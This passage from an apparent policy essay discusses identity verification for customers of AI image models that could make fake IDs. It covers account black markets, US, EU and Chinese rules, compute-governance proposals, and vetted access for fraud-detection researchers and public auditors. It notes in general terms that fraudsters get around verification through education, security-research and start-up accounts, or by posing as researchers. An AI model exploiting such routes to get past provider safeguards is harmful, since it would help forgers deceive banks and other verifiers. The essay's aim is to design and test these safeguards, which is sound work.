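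This shows that the checks didn't close the market, but they might have made it smaller. Continued low prices are some evidence that they didn't, since a shortage of accounts should raise prices. But Qian also suggests that sellers may subsidise their prices by selling customers' data or secretly substituting cheaper models, so the price is weak evidence of how hard accounts are to get. Buyers in this market mostly want help with programming, and their demand is probably much larger and steadier than the demand for fake licences.

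A provider could test whether ID checks reduce misuse by requiring ID from a random sample of new API customers and comparing their later violations with those of other new customers. It would learn far more this way than by comparing verified accounts with unverified ones. Anthropic asks for ID partly when an account looks suspicious, so verified accounts could have a worse record even if verification works. The provider should also count the customers who abandon sign-up, because a check could appear to reduce misuse simply by driving people away.

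### Must AI companies identify their customers?

No general US or EU law appears to require image model providers to identify their customers the way banks must. US companies must avoid dealing with people under sanctions, though, which gives them a reason to know who is paying. Anthropic says its identity checks help it comply with legal obligations, but doesn't specify which ones on its help page.

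The closest American proposal, issued by the Commerce Department in January 2024, would have required US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers who rent computing infrastructure. It was still only a proposal in 2025. Unlike the checks described above, such a rule could reach people who rent a server to run an open-weight model. It wouldn't affect American customers or people using their own computers.

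Chip exporters already do some checks on buyers, mostly by collecting documents to confirm that a buyer isn't a front for a restricted customer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes requiring more, including a signed form confirming that the exporter has established who ultimately owns the buyer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies identify customers whose computing use exceeds a set threshold. Both proposals target powerful AI systems. Making fake passports takes far too little computing power to reach such a threshold.

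China goes further with its "deep synthesis" rules, in force since January 2023. They require providers of services that generate or alter media to verify users' real identities, for example through a phone number or national ID number, and bar providers from offering publishing services to unverified users. A phone number is enough partly because Chinese mobile users must register their SIM cards with ID. It would be much weaker evidence of identity in a country where people can buy SIM cards anonymously.

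### Access for people who build fraud detectors

Verification is most useful when a customer has a good reason to request something the provider normally refuses. A researcher who needs 5,000 fake Spanish licences to train a detector looks the same to the provider as a forger who claims to be doing that research, because both rely on unverified claims of authority. An ID check alone doesn't distinguish them, since a forger can also have a genuine passport.

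A Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), recommends that developers who restrict access to models with dangerous capabilities set separate policies on which uses to allow and which users to trust. Both policies matter here because a real bank employee might ask for documents that no bank needs, and an impostor might submit a sensible research proposal.

OpenAI's case-by-case exceptions combine the two. OpenAI considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply, and it may require written terms. An approval covers only that partner, use and set of conditions. OpenAI's worked example concerns national security and law enforcement, but the same structure would suit a verification company. The contract could limit the company to specified types of documents with invented names and faces, and set out who can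 open the files and when they must be deleted. The exception should apply to a separate project, so that employees can't use it from their ordinary accounts.

The researchers may need files without watermarks, so the provider can keep a fingerprint of each file instead. If a file later turned up in a bank application, the provider would know which laboratory had lost control of it.

Fraudsters will try to use this route. Anthropic said in February that people most commonly created fraudulent accounts through education accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, and that it had tightened verification for these. A university email address should therefore not be enough. The provider should contact the institution through its published details and have a named supervisor take responsibility for the files.

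A cautious provider may approve only large, familiar organisations. xAI's 2025 risk framework gives third-party safety auditors and large enterprise customers under contract as examples of trusted users who might receive answers to otherwise restricted requests. A two-person start-up or a fact-checking group in Dhaka would struggle to qualify. An independent body, perhaps a group of universities, could vet applicants for several providers at once. Small teams would not have to repeat the vetting, and each provider would have less power to exclude its critics.

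Providers should treat public audits differently, letting anyone request a limited number of fake IDs from an ordinary account, provided they report the results and don't use the images to deceive anyone. OpenAI's usage policies prohibit "unsolicited safety testing", which could cover outside tests of whether ChatGPT makes fake IDs. If auditors had to get an exception first, the company could choose who tests it. The results also wouldn't show how ChatGPT responds to ordinary customers, because the auditors' accounts would have permission to generate fake IDs.
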